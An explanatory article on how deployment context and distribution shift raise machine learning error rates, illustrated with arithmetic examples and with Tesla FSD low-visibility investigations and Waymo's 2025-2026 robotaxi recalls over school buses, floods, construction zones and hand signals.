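# Context sensitivity in deployed machine learning systems, and how uncertainty about the situation becomes prediction error

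## What context is and how it enters a model's error rate

A machine learning model is context-sensitive when its output and accuracy depend on the situation in which it is used. A model is a program that has learned from examples to turn an input, such as a camera image or a patient's record, into an output, such as a class, a number or a forecast. Its developers train it on one collection of examples and measure its accuracy on another, so the measured accuracy holds for the mix of situations in the test data. Once deployed, the model receives inputs that nobody has checked in advance. If it starts to rain, a hospital buys a new scanner, or a city moves a traffic lane, the model may make more errors even though the model itself has not changed.

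A model's prediction error is the difference between its output and the true value. Explaining how the situation affects this error takes a few definitions and some simple arithmetic.

### What counts as context

Dey's *Understanding and Using Context* (2001) defines context as "any information that can be used to characterise the situation of an entity". Dey counts as an entity anyone or anything that matters when a user interacts with an application, such as a place, an object, another person, the user or the application itself. The paper is about software that adapts to its surroundings, but the definition also applies to machine learning because it treats context as information, which is what a model takes as input.

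Dey's example is an indoor tour guide on a mobile device. The presence of companions is context for this guide because people who travel together may care about particular sites, but the weather is not, since it makes no difference indoors. *Towards a Better Understanding of Context and Context-Awareness*, an earlier paper by Dey and Abowd, treats the weather forecast as context for an outdoor guide that schedules tours. The same fact can therefore be context for one system and irrelevant to another. For a machine learning model, it seems natural to count a fact about the situation as context if it bears on the right answer or on the model's chance of giving it.

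Dey and Abowd also rank the kinds of context. They put location, identity, activity and time first, and a system uses these to look up most other facts. For example, it needs a place and a date to get a weather forecast. A guide with the wrong location will therefore fetch the forecast for the wrong town, even if the forecast itself is good.

The true situation must be distinguished from the sensed context, which is the system's representation of its situation, built from sensors, records or text. This representation may be incomplete or wrong. Dey and Abowd reviewed an older definition, which they found too hard to apply, that equated context with the information the user's computer has about the user's environment. This definition of context is too narrow, but it describes well what a deployed system has to act on. Situational uncertainty is the system's uncertainty about which situation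 it is in.

Software design can hide that uncertainty. Dey's Context Toolkit, a set of components for building such applications, supplies an application with context without requiring it to handle the details of how sensors obtained it. One component can combine all the readings from a conference room into the conclusion that a meeting is under way. This saves programmers a lot of work, but unless the uncertainty is passed along too, the application receives "meeting under way" as a fact, even if one of the sensors has failed.

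### Error estimates outside the training range

Many models come with an estimate of their own error, and that estimate also depends on the situation. Suppose an engineer fits a straight line to many observations with inputs between 0 and 10, where each output equals the input, give or take 1. The usual error band around the line is calculated from the scatter of those observations. Suppose also that the true relation levels off, so that every input above 10 gives an output near 10. For an input of 20, the line predicts about 20, with a band of a few units at most, but the true output is about 10. The band is not a valid estimate of the error for such inputs because it assumes that the line continues, which no observation in the training data could have tested.

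Gaussian process regression, which assumes little more than that the curve is smooth, gives an uncertainty band that widens as the input moves away from the observations. How fast it widens still depends on how smooth the engineer assumed the curve to be. A cruder safeguard is to flag every input outside the range of the training data. The operator then knows that the error estimate no longer applies, but not how large the error is.

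A prediction can involve two kinds of uncertainty. Stochastic uncertainty comes from variation in the inputs. For example, two photographs of the same wet road differ because the drops land differently on the lens. Subjective uncertainty comes from missing knowledge about features, parameters or conditions, such as whether the road is wet at all. Most uncertainty about the situation is subjective, so better information can reduce it.

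A bolder suggestion is that context lies at the root of all errors in machine learning. Errors within one fixed situation count against it. Keep the camera, the road and the light exactly the same, and at least three sources of error remain:

- Measurements are noisy. A model that predicts 7 with a margin of 4 may be doing as well as the data allow.
- Data are finite. A slope estimated from 50 observations will differ a little from the true slope.
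- The model may have the wrong form. A straight line through a curved relation goes wrong inside the training range too, and its band can assign 95% probability to an interval in which the next value almost never falls.

The situation in which a model is used affects how often its existing weaknesses cause errors, and sometimes it changes the right answer. This narrower claim holds up better than the broader suggestion, which one could rescue by counting every unmeasured influence as context. Dey's definition is broad enough to allow that, but "context caused the error" would then mean only that something unknown caused it, and no observation could count against that explanation.

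### Covariate shift, label shift and concept shift

Distribution shift, or dataset shift, occurs when the data a model receives in use differ from the data it was trained and tested on. *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) sorted out the field's inconsistent terminology. It defines the shift as any difference between training and use in the joint distribution P(y, x), where x is the input and y is the correct answer. This distribution gives the probability of every combination of input and answer, and different parts of it can change.

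In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes, but the probability of each answer given the input, P(y|x), stays the same. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, gives the example of a classifier that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and is then given only cartoons. The correct label for a cartoon cat is still "cat", but the model was never trained on cartoons.

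In label shift, which Moreno-Torres and colleagues call prior probability shift, the frequency of each correct answer, P(y), changes while the distribution of inputs for each answer, P(x|y), stays the same. During flu season, for example, more of the people who come in with a cough have flu, but the symptoms of flu are the same as before. A model trained on summer data will therefore underestimate how likely flu is. Moreno-Torres and colleagues show the effect with two equally common classes whose inputs centre on −1.5 and 1.5, so the best dividing line is at 0. When the second class grows to 80% of cases, the best line moves towards the centre of the rarer class, and a model that keeps the old line makes more mistakes than one that uses the new line.

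Concept shift is a change in the relation between input and correct answer. Dive into Deep Learning gives the example of names for soft drinks, which differ across the United States, so a translation system that learned one region's usage will pick the wrong word in another. Moreno-Torres and colleagues rate concept shift as the hardest kind of shift to deal with, and an extreme case from the same textbook shows why. If the correct label for every cat became "dog" and the correct label for every dog became "cat", while the pictures stayed the same, statistical tests comparing new inputs with old ones would detect no change, but the classifier would be wrong almost every time.

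If engineers know which shift they face, they can sometimes correct for it. Under covariate shift, they can weight each training example by how common similar examples are in use relative to training. Under label shift, they can estimate the new class frequencies without any new labels. Suppose a model flags 90% of patients with flu and 10% of everyone else. If a share p of patients has flu, the model will flag 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) of them, so if it flags 26%, p must be 20%. This calculation assumes that the 90% and 10% rates still hold. If another illness with the same symptoms arrives, the model will flag more of the patients without flu, and the equation will give too high a value for p.

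Sometimes the frequencies and the relation between inputs and answers change together. Moreno-Torres and colleagues thought this rarer than the pure cases, and too hard to solve. Groh (2022), in *Identifying the Context Shift between Test Benchmarks and Production Data*, instead holds that most real shifts involve inputs, answers and the relation between them at once. Neither work counts cases. Ordinary experience supports Groh's view, since moving to a new hospital can easily change the scanner, the share of seriously ill patients and the habits of diagnosis together.

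### Groh's context shift

Groh argues more broadly that distribution shift is only a symptom. Two datasets differ because something changed in how people created, collected or selected them, and a formula for the difference doesn't identify that cause. Groh proposes calling the cause context shift, which is a change in the process behind the data that a person would recognise as meaningful, such as a different skin tone in medical photographs or a different number of people in a video.

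Groh names three drivers. The first is sample selection bias, which arises when the training data leave out part of the population. Dive into Deep Learning describes a start-up that was developing a blood test for a disease of older men and took its healthy samples from university students, because healthy older men were hard to recruit. A classifier could separate the two groups almost perfectly by age, hormones or diet while learning almost nothing about the disease. The second driver is adversarial perturbations, which are small deliberate changes, like a sticker on a stop sign, that mislead a model but not a person. The third is non-stationarity, which means that conditions change after data collection ends. The model itself can cause the change. If a lender approves applicants because they wear Oxford shoes, soon all applicants will wear them, and repayment will not improve.

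Groh therefore proposes that experts list the conditions under which a model is likely to fail, that evaluators keep producing fresh test data by a specified process, and that developers state where they expect the model to work. Groh cites a standard neural network that classified facial expressions into seven categories with 48.6% accuracy on one public test set and 94.8% on another. These results give a buyer very little idea of how accurate the model would be in an office or a car.

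Groh's trust in expert intuition is the weaker part of the argument, and one of the paper's own examples is evidence against it. Researchers built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two widely used image collections, following the original procedures closely. Accuracy fell by 3% to 15% across dozens of models. No obvious, meaningful change in the pictures explained the drop, so an expert who had listed every condition that seemed to matter would probably have missed the cause.

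### The error rate as a sum over situations

Whatever one calls the cause, its effect on the error rate follows a simple rule. Divide all inputs into situations that do not overlap and that together cover everything. Then

overall error = Σ P(s) × E(s),

where the sum runs over the situations s, P(s) is the share of inputs that come from situation s, and E(s) is the model's error rate in it. The overall error can change because the shares change, because the error rates within situations change, or both. If P and E are the values in testing and P′ and E′ those in use, the change is exactly

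Σ (P′(s) − P(s)) × E(s) + Σ P′(s) × (E′(s) − E(s)).

A hypothetical model for a car's camera errs on 2% of inputs in clear weather and 12% in rain. Rain makes up 5% of the test data, so the test error is 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 12% = 2.5%. If the car moves to a wetter region, where rain makes up 30% of inputs, the error becomes 0.70 × 2% + 0.30 × 12% = 5.0%. The model and its error rates in clear weather and in rain stay the same, but the overall error doubles because a larger share of inputs comes from rain.

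If the developers had known the new climate, they could have predicted this from the old test data. Counting each rainy example six times (0.30 ÷ 0.05) and each clear one about 0.74 times would have given an error rate of 5.0%. If the test data had contained no rain, they would have had no rainy examples to reweight and would have had to rely on the straight line and its useless band.

A model's stated confidence can also be right on average but wrong in a particular situation. A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches its observed accuracy, so that 90% of the answers it gives at 90% confidence are right. Suppose the camera model gives every answer 97.5% confidence. It would pass a calibration check on the pooled test data, where 97.5% of its answers are right. But it is overconfident in rain, where only 88% are right, and in the wetter region, where 95% are right overall.

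If the system is uncertain whether it is raining, its expected error lies between the clear-weather rate of 2% and the rain rate of 12%. With a probability r of rain, the expected error is 2% + r × 10%, or 7% when rain and clear weather are equally likely. If the system sets r to 0.1 during a downpour, its expected error is 3%, but its actual error rate is 12%.

### A rain sensor that misses some of the rain

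One answer is to keep the model out of conditions it handles poorly, such as rain. The operational design domain (ODD) of an automated system is the stated set of conditions in which its makers intend it to work. For a vehicle, these include road types, area, speed range, weather and time of day. Scope compliance, meaning whether the model is operating in the conditions for which its makers built and tested it, is one of three sources of uncertainty about an output, along with model fit and input quality. The system can enforce an ODD only according to the conditions it senses, which may differ from the true conditions to which the ODD refers.

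The car could have a rain sensor that stops the system when it detects rain. If the sensor never raises a false alarm but misses 20% of the rain, the car in the wetter region still drives on 76% of all inputs: the 70% that are clear and the 6% that are rainy but undetected. If the misses are random, the model's error rate in undetected rain is the usual 12%, so the car acts on errors in 1.4% + 0.06 × 12% = 2.12% of all inputs.

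The sensor may not miss rain at random. It might miss the rain that is hardest for the model, on which the model's error rate is 30%. The average error rate over all rain can still be 12% if the model errs on 7.5% of the rain the sensor catches. The errors acted on then come to 1.4% + 0.06 × 30% = 3.2%.

| Case | Errors in clear weather, % of all inputs | Errors in rain, % of all inputs | Total |
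|---|---|---|---|
| Test data, 5% rain | 1.9 | 0.6 | 2.5 |
| In use, 30% rain | 1.4 | 3.6 | 5.0 |
| In use, sensor misses rain at random | 1.4 | 0.72 | 2.12 |
| In use, sensor misses the hardest rain | 1.4 | 1.8 | 3.2 |

The sensor catches 80% of the rain in both of the last two rows, but it removes 80% of the rain errors in one and 50% in the other. If every rain error fell within the rain that the sensor misses, the total error rate would return to 5.0%, and the car would have stopped for 24% of its inputs without preventing any errors. Judging such a monitor therefore requires both its detection rate and the model's error rate in the cases it misses.

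Sensor faults and model faults tend to coincide because they often have the same cause, especially when the monitor and the model use the same sensor. A US investigation of Tesla provides a real example. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a driver-assistance system that requires an attentive driver. When Tesla began to drop radar in mid-2021 and rely on cameras alone, it added software to detect when the cameras could no longer see well. In March 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, moved its inquiry into that software to the stage it must complete before it can seek a recall. Malay Mail's *US widens Tesla FSD probe to 3.2 million vehicles after nine crashes* (2026), a Reuters report, lists nine incidents that may be tied to the problem, one of them fatal, and six more under examination. According to the regulator's text, quoted in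 Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*, the system failed to detect conditions such as glare or dust, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. In each of these crashes, FSD had also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

NHTSA's investigation is weak evidence of how often the monitor and the tracking fail together, because NHTSA looked at crashes. A crash is most likely when both fail, so drives on which one of them worked are seldom included. The mechanism is better evidence that the failures are linked. Glare that blinds a camera hides the car in front and also removes some of the information the software needs to detect that anything is hidden. Tesla's own analysis suggested that a later update to the detection software might have affected three of the incidents.

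### Four ways a situation can produce an error

The formula counts all errors equally, but to prevent further errors, an engineer has to know where they arise between the situation and the output. There are four possible places.

The system may not sense the situation at all. A car without a rain sensor has no input for rain, and nothing recorded with the students' blood samples indicated that age would separate the students from the patients. Fixing this requires another sensor or another field in the record, and more training on the old inputs can't replace it.

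The system may sense the situation but classify it incorrectly. For example, it may label three people waiting out the rain in a conference room as a meeting, or classify wet asphalt as dry. More training can help, as can designing the system to retain its uncertainty about the situation and pass it on.

A model may also identify the situation correctly and still give the wrong output. The camera model's error in rain would stay at 12% even with a perfect rain sensor if the model had never learned to use the sensor's signal. A warning that comes too late for the driver to react is also an error of this kind.

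Finally, a system can sense something and then lose track of it. A car may track the vehicle ahead for several seconds, lose it when sunlight hits the lens, and continue as if the lane were empty. The fault lies in how the system carries information from one moment to the next.

These can look identical from the outside. An investigator needs a record of how the system interpreted its situation at the time to tell them apart, and such records are not always good enough. Jalopnik, citing the regulator's text, reports that Tesla described limits in its data and labelling that kept it from identifying crashes uniformly. NHTSA believes some crashes may have gone unreported as a result.

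## Waymo's robotaxis: school buses, floods, closed lanes and hand signals, 2025–2026

Waymo's recalls are a more detailed record of how a driving system interpreted its situation. According to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, Waymo, an Alphabet subsidiary, runs driverless taxis in 15 US metropolitan areas. When a company in the United States recalls vehicles over a safety defect, it has to tell NHTSA what the defect is, what led to the recall and how it will fix the defect. Waymo owns its cars and updates their software itself, so it can carry out a recall without taking any car to a garage.

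Five recalls that Waymo filed between December 2025 and November 2026 concern situations that its cars misinterpreted or handled badly. In each case the defect was in the automated driving system, which detects what is around the car, predicts how other road users will move and chooses how to drive. The descriptions of these failures come from Waymo, which knows the software best but also has an interest in how the failures look.

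### School buses and a new way of predicting intentions

Drivers in the United States must generally stop for a school bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars slowed or stopped for such buses and then drove on too early. Waymo explained the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which covers 3,067 vehicles.

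The cars already had a function that keeps them from holding up what Waymo calls priority vehicles, among them public buses and school buses. According to Waymo, it caused no trouble of this kind until the software release of August 20, 2025, which changed the method for predicting what other road users intend to do. Waymo deployed that release broadly in mid-September. The function and the new method together produced this sequence:

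1. The car detects the school bus and slows down or stops.
2. The new method predicts what the bus, or another priority vehicle nearby, is going to do.
3. From this prediction, the system calculates that the car may be in that vehicle's way.
4. The car drives on to clear the way, although the bus still has its lights flashing or its stop arm out.

The cars therefore sensed the bus, but the system wrongly classified the encounter as one in which another vehicle was waiting for the car to move. This is a misclassified situation, one of the four ways a situation can produce an error.

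The function that clears the way began to receive different inputs because Waymo had changed the software that supplies them. This distribution shift started inside the car and didn't require any change on the street. Engineers who test each part separately can easily miss such a shift, since a new prediction method can be better on average and still be wrong more often beside a school bus.

Waymo's fleet monitoring detected the first known case on September 22, when a car slowed to 5 mph and then drove on before the bus had retracted its stop arm. NHTSA opened an investigation on October 17 in response to media reports (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). During October, Waymo's engineers investigated a rise in such cases and found the cause. The company installed corrected software on all affected cars between November 5 and 17, starting 44 days after the first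 known case. Waymo reported to NHTSA 12 citations for the behaviour, all dated between September 25 and November 14, and no collisions.

The corrected software no longer puts clearing the way ahead of staying stopped for a bus with flashing lights or an extended stop arm. Waymo did not report any change to the prediction method, so a car may still wrongly calculate that it is blocking the bus, but that error should no longer make it move. This seems sensible, because flashing lights are much easier to verify than a bus driver's intentions, though the change helps only if the car recognises the lights or the arm.

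Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo believed the update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses. The school district of Austin, Texas, disagreed. It had documented 19 violations, and its lawyer wrote that five of them came after a November 5 letter in which Waymo had offered reassurance about its updates, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. Some of those five cars may not yet have had the new software, but that does not explain the incidents after November 17, of which Austin officials counted at least three, according to The Washington Times (2025).

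A year later, on November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 vehicles to examine whether Waymo's fix had worked. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, a Reuters report, states that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix. Waymo replied that it had significantly improved the cars' behaviour and had received no citations since March 2026.

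Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out that the public version of the agency's document hides the total, which makes "most" hard to interpret. The faulty software was in wide use for about two months before the fix was complete, and almost twelve months have passed since. If NHTSA had counted 10 incidents in the first period and 20 in the second, two thirds would have come after the fix, but the monthly number would have fallen from 5 to fewer than 2. In a growing fleet, the rate per car would have fallen further. The query is therefore good evidence that violations continued after the fix, but only weak evidence that the fix achieved nothing. Waymo's count of citations is also hard to interpret, because a car can pass a bus without being cited, and schools close for the summer.

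The later incidents may also have other causes. *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix*, a weak source because it comes from the news aggregator HeadTopics, describes a car that stopped behind a school bus in January 2026 and drove on after a remote assistant mistakenly confirmed that no children were present. If this account is right, a person misread the situation and the car acted on that error.

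### Flood water on a 40 mph road

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* places the incident in San Antonio, Texas. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles because they might slow down but not stop for such water on faster roads.

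Here the system identified the hazard and still gave the wrong output. Its uncertainty about the depth does not fully explain the decision, which should also depend on how bad each mistake would be. Let p be the probability that the water is too deep, L the loss from driving into deep water, and C the loss from stopping. The car should stop when p × L is greater than C. If losing control in a flood is 200 times as bad as a needless stop, the car should stop whenever p exceeds 0.5%. At an estimated probability of 10%, it should therefore stop, even though the water is probably shallow.

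Slowing down is a reasonable compromise for many uncertain hazards because it gives the sensors more time and makes any impact less severe. It helps much less in deep water, where even a slow car can lose control. Waymo did not explain why the problem was limited to faster roads. The system may have given more weight to the danger of being hit from behind, which makes stopping more dangerous on a fast road than on a side street.

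On the day of the incident, Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to restrict its cars from operating at times and in places where faster roads had a raised risk of flooding. The company therefore no longer relies on a car to respond correctly to water it has already reached, but somebody must predict where the water will be. When NHTSA acknowledged the recall, it noted that Waymo had not supplied a final remedy and required an amended report.

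The following month, Waymo paused its service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Either the forecasts and maps missed some of the floods, or the floods were on slower streets, which the April restrictions did not target.

### Thirteen entries into construction zones

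Waymo was also expanding to more kinds of road. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* reports that the company began running robotaxis on Californian freeways in November 2025. Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* records that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) approved a larger operational design domain, or set of intended operating conditions, in the same month. Each extension adds new situations to the average, including some that the company has had less chance to observe.

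The next recall, of 3,871 vehicles, followed 13 entries into freeway construction zones, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). In Phoenix, one car on April 11 and five on April 19 failed to recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them into pre-planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures to improve how the cars recognised and responded to closures. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and entered lanes with active construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day.

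Waymo named two causes, joined by "and/or". Some cars failed to recognise the construction zone, which is an error in classifying the situation. Some gave too much priority to avoiding another hazard on the freeway, which is a wrong response that could occur even if the car had identified the zone correctly. For example, a car may detect both a slow truck and a row of cones, yet steer through the cones to avoid the truck. Waymo did not say how many of the seven cars each cause affected.

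Elliot Slade, who was in a Waymo car that drove through a construction zone in May, told CBS News that there were construction signs and lights, with police in the distance, "and it sped up". The car could have sped up because it had not recognised the zone or to get away from something else, and an observer could not tell which from its behaviour alone.

Twelve of the 13 entries happened on two days. Cars with the same software tend to make the same mistake at the same place until somebody intervenes, whereas when one human driver misreads a closure, the next may well read it correctly. A single closure can therefore produce five or seven errors, so the 13 entries are closer to three independent observations. For the same reason, a fleet can go for months without such an error and then have several in one night, which makes the months without errors weaker evidence of safety than the number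 of miles suggests.

Waymo described the remedy only in general terms in the recall report it submitted to NHTSA on June 17, and gave the details in the amended report of July 2. New software improved the recognition of construction zones, ranked them above other freeway hazards and slowed the car when it detected that it might be inside one. Waymo also improved how it identified planned closures and enabled more remote assistance for cars that had entered a zone. The speed rule is the most interesting change because it applies while the system is still uncertain whether the car is in a construction zone.

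Engadget reports that freeway service restarted in July, but Waymo told NHTSA that it began to resume freeway operations on June 25. Waymo's statement is the better evidence because it gives a specific date and was made to the company's regulator.

### Closed lanes again, and California's freeway ban

The summer's software update did not end the problem. In November 2026, Waymo recalled 4,488 vehicles, apparently its whole driverless fleet, because they might enter a closed freeway lane and keep driving in it. Recall 26E086 lists eight incidents between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from these incidents.

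California's DMV had already prohibited Waymo, on November 11, from operating or testing driverless cars on the state's freeways, calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". It cited three cars that had entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame and one that had tried to pass police vehicles on Interstate 280. CBS News reports that the DMV stressed that the November incidents came despite an earlier restriction and after the corrective measures that followed the incidents in May. Waymo then suspended freeway rides in its other markets too.

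It is unclear how the incidents in the DMV's statement match those in the recall. The three cars near Burlingame seem to match the three incidents of November 9, but Rivers puts them one day before the encounter with the police, and Engadget reports that the three cars entered on separate occasions. Adding the DMV's cases to Waymo's eleven could therefore count some twice.

On Interstate 280, a Waymo car moved briefly onto the shoulder as it tried to pass police cars during a traffic break, or rolling roadblock, in which police drive slowly in front of traffic to hold it back. In normal traffic, a slow vehicle ahead and free space beside it are a good reason to overtake. During a traffic break, overtaking is wrong even if the positions and speeds are the same. The car probably detected the police cars as vehicles but failed to classify what they were doing, although the reports do not establish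 this.

Waymo attributes the closed-lane recall to "unusual circumstances", according to *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, another Reuters report, in The Straits Times. This leaves open whether the cars failed to recognise the closures or recognised them but prioritised something else, which matters for judging the summer's remedy because it addressed both faults. The remedy was too weak if the later entries involve the same fault as in May, but if they happened at a new kind of closure, it worked where Waymo had tested it and did not carry over. Waymo had also expanded its service area across Sacramento, the Bay Area and San Diego in August, so its cars may have been encountering more closures than in early summer.

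### An officer hidden by passing traffic

Waymo filed another recall on the same day, number 26E087, over how its cars respond to officers directing traffic by hand. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* describes the collision behind it. On May 8, 2026, a Waymo car stopped at an intersection when an officer signalled it to. Cross traffic then briefly blocked the car's view of the officer. The intersection looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. AutoSpies is an enthusiasts' website, but The Straits Times confirms that the car followed the officer's directions until something blocked its view of the officer.

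The car had sensed the situation, classified it correctly and responded correctly, but then lost track of it. An order to stop still applies when the person who gave it is out of sight, so the system has to retain the order.

Some arithmetic shows how a system can lose an order that it had understood. Suppose it is 99% sure that the order still stands when a van passes in front of the officer. If it takes into account that the van blocks its view, the fact that it sees no officer tells it nothing, and the probability stays at 99%. Now suppose that it treats the view as clear. It assumes that it would miss an officer who was there only 5% of the time, and that nobody would be visible if the order had ended. After one look without an officer, the probability that the order stands falls to

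0.99 × 0.05 ÷ (0.99 × 0.05 + 0.01 × 1) = 83%.

After a second such look, it falls to 20% if the two looks are independent. The error comes from treating an officer who is out of view as one who has left. Waymo's system may store such information differently, or may not have stored the order at all, but any system that tracks people through traffic has to distinguish the two cases.

The collision also shows why the order mattered, since the officer could perhaps see the vehicle behind the obstruction and the car could not. A human signal is most valuable where the car's sensors miss something, but the person signalling is also more likely to have a poor view there. The safeguard and the system it protects therefore tend to fail together, as with Tesla's cameras in glare.

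Waymo began installing new software for hand signals in mid-September and finished on November 6, almost six months after the collision. There is no public count of failures since then to compare with the period before.

### The San Francisco power outage

In the five recalls, the cars moved when they should have stayed where they were or turned back. During a power failure in San Francisco on December 20, 2025, Waymo's cars instead reportedly stopped in traffic lanes and in the middle of intersections. California's Public Utilities Commission asked Waymo about these reports, and Waymo's reply reproduces the questions.

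The reported figures come from weaker sources. Machine Herald (2026), an automated news site that cites TechCrunch, reports that nearly 1,600 vehicles stopped for at least two minutes and that people had to move more than 60 by hand. The larger number may count stops rather than separate cars, since it would be about half of the 3,067 cars in that month's nationwide recall. An emergency dispatcher waited 53 minutes on Waymo's phone line for first responders. HeadTopics adds that the cars stalled at traffic lights that had lost power and that one emergency vehicle was delayed by 40 minutes.

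Drivers in California must stop at an intersection where the traffic lights are out and take turns crossing. A robotaxi that stays put has either failed to recognise that the lights are out or recognised it and not taken its turn, and the published figures do not distinguish the two cases. Waiting is safe for a single car whose software is uncertain, but dangerous when hundreds of cars do it at once, because they block streets that ambulances need.

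Remote assistance has a similar limit. Suppose a company's remote staff can answer 50 requests a minute and normally receive 10. If a power failure raises the number to 200, the queue grows by 150 a minute, and cars that would have waited seconds wait much longer. A staffing level that is sensible when cars become uncertain at different times is too low when a power failure makes them all uncertain at once. The dispatcher's 53-minute wait suggests that Waymo's telephone line had a similar backlog, but it does not prove that the cars' requests did.

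### What the filings leave out about the software

Waymo did not say in its three recall reports for school buses, floods and construction zones whether a trained model or a rule written by engineers was at fault. Each time, it left empty the field on NHTSA's form for the cause of the defect. NHTSA classifies the component only as self-driving software in its acknowledgement of the construction-zone recall.

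The school bus report comes closest to showing whether a learned model was involved, since it names the method for predicting intentions. Developers normally train such methods on recorded traffic, so this method was probably a learned model. The function that clears the way could be a written rule, a learned preference or a mixture of the two. The other reports use verbs such as "prioritise" and "recognise", which could describe either rules or learned models.

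If the cause is a rule that ranks cones below slow trucks, engineers can read the rule, correct it and test the correction on every closure they can think of. A model trained on too few closures needs more examples, and its accuracy at a new kind of closure is uncertain until someone measures it. Without knowing which is the cause, people outside the company cannot judge whether a fix for the closures in Phoenix should have worked in Burlingame.

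### New software or a narrower operating domain

Waymo used new software to try to lower the error rate within a situation. It also narrowed the operational design domain, which leaves that error rate unchanged but reduces the share of driving that takes place in the situation, ideally to zero.

| Recall | Vehicles | Error | Remedy | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School buses (25E084) | 3,067 | Misread the encounter with the bus | New software, November 2025 | More violations, and an NHTSA query in November 2026 |
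| Floods (26E026) | 3,791 | Detected water but did not stop | Narrower domain, April 2026 | More flooded streets, and pauses in Georgia and Texas in May |
| Construction zones (26E035) | 3,871 | Missed the zone or gave another hazard priority | Freeway pause in May, new software in June 2026 | More closed-lane incidents from October |
| Closed lanes (26E086) | 4,488 | Not clear from public reports | Freeway pause, November 2026 | No final remedy by November 30 |
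| Hand signals (26E087) | 4,488 | Lost track of an officer's order | New software, September to November 2026 | Too early to tell |

The software remedies have a poor record so far. Violations continued after the school bus update, and cars entered closed lanes again about three months after the construction-zone update. The table may make the updates look worse than they are, because it includes only problems serious enough for a recall, and an update that removed a fault completely would have attracted no attention. Both updates may also have lowered the error rate a good deal without bringing it close to zero.

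A narrower domain works well if the car can reliably identify its boundary. Freeways are on the map and do not move, so a car can avoid them whatever the weather or the state of its cameras. As long as Waymo keeps its driverless cars off freeways, they cannot enter a closed freeway lane. Floods are much harder to exclude. The April 2026 restriction depended on forecasts and maps, so if an unexpected street floods, it is outside the permitted domain but the cars have no information showing that. Construction zones fall between the two. Waymo can map a planned closure in advance, but not a traffic break that police begin a minute before the car arrives.

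The freeway ban is a reliable boundary, but to avoid a few closed lanes, Waymo gave up every mile of freeway, including the great majority where its cars had no trouble. Engadget notes that the loss could change routes, the length of rides and their cost compared with Uber and Lyft. It could also make travel less safe. Passengers who find the ride too slow may choose a human driver, and trips that used to take the freeway will now pass more intersections and pedestrians. If Waymo's cars are as safe as the company claims, crashes elsewhere will offset some of those the ban prevents.

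Austin's school district had asked Waymo to stop driving at the times when children are usually picked up and dropped off. A limit based on time is even more reliable than one based on location, and this one would have kept the cars off the road for only a few hours a day. On November 24, 2025, NHTSA official Topka (2025) asked Waymo in *School Bus Follow Up Austin* whether it had stopped driving at those times or planned to. As a temporary measure, the district's proposal was better than relying on the new software alone, because violations had continued after Waymo's reassurance and nobody yet knew why.

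The two remedies are most useful in sequence. In May and June 2026, Waymo paused freeway service, changed the software and resumed. The decision to resume was the weak point. By June 25, Waymo could have tested the update in simulation and with drivers on board, but its driverless cars had not yet encountered an autumn's worth of real closures. California now requires Waymo to show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles before it will lift the ban.

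### How a low crash rate can hide a dangerous situation

Waymo answers criticism by citing its overall record. It claims that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. At the time of the school bus recall, it also said that they had one-twelfth as many injury crashes involving pedestrians, as Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025) reports. These are the company's own comparisons, but an analysis of federal data in the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling.

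The same newspaper reports that accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the fleet grew. The two findings are compatible, because a fleet that drove four times as many miles with a crash rate a quarter lower would have three times as many crashes.

A low average can also coexist with a very high error rate in a rare situation. Suppose that closed lanes account for one mile in 10,000. Human drivers have 20 serious crashes per 100 million miles in ordinary traffic and 200 in closed lanes. The robotaxis have 1 in ordinary traffic and 2,000 in closed lanes. These numbers are invented, but they give realistic proportions for the overall rates:

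- Human drivers: 0.9999 × 20 + 0.0001 × 200 = 20.0
- Robotaxis: 0.9999 × 1 + 0.0001 × 2,000 = 1.2

The robotaxis have 94% fewer serious crashes than human drivers overall, but in closed lanes they are ten times as dangerous. Nobody could detect this problem from the overall figure, because it would improve only to 95% if the robotaxis never crashed in closed lanes.

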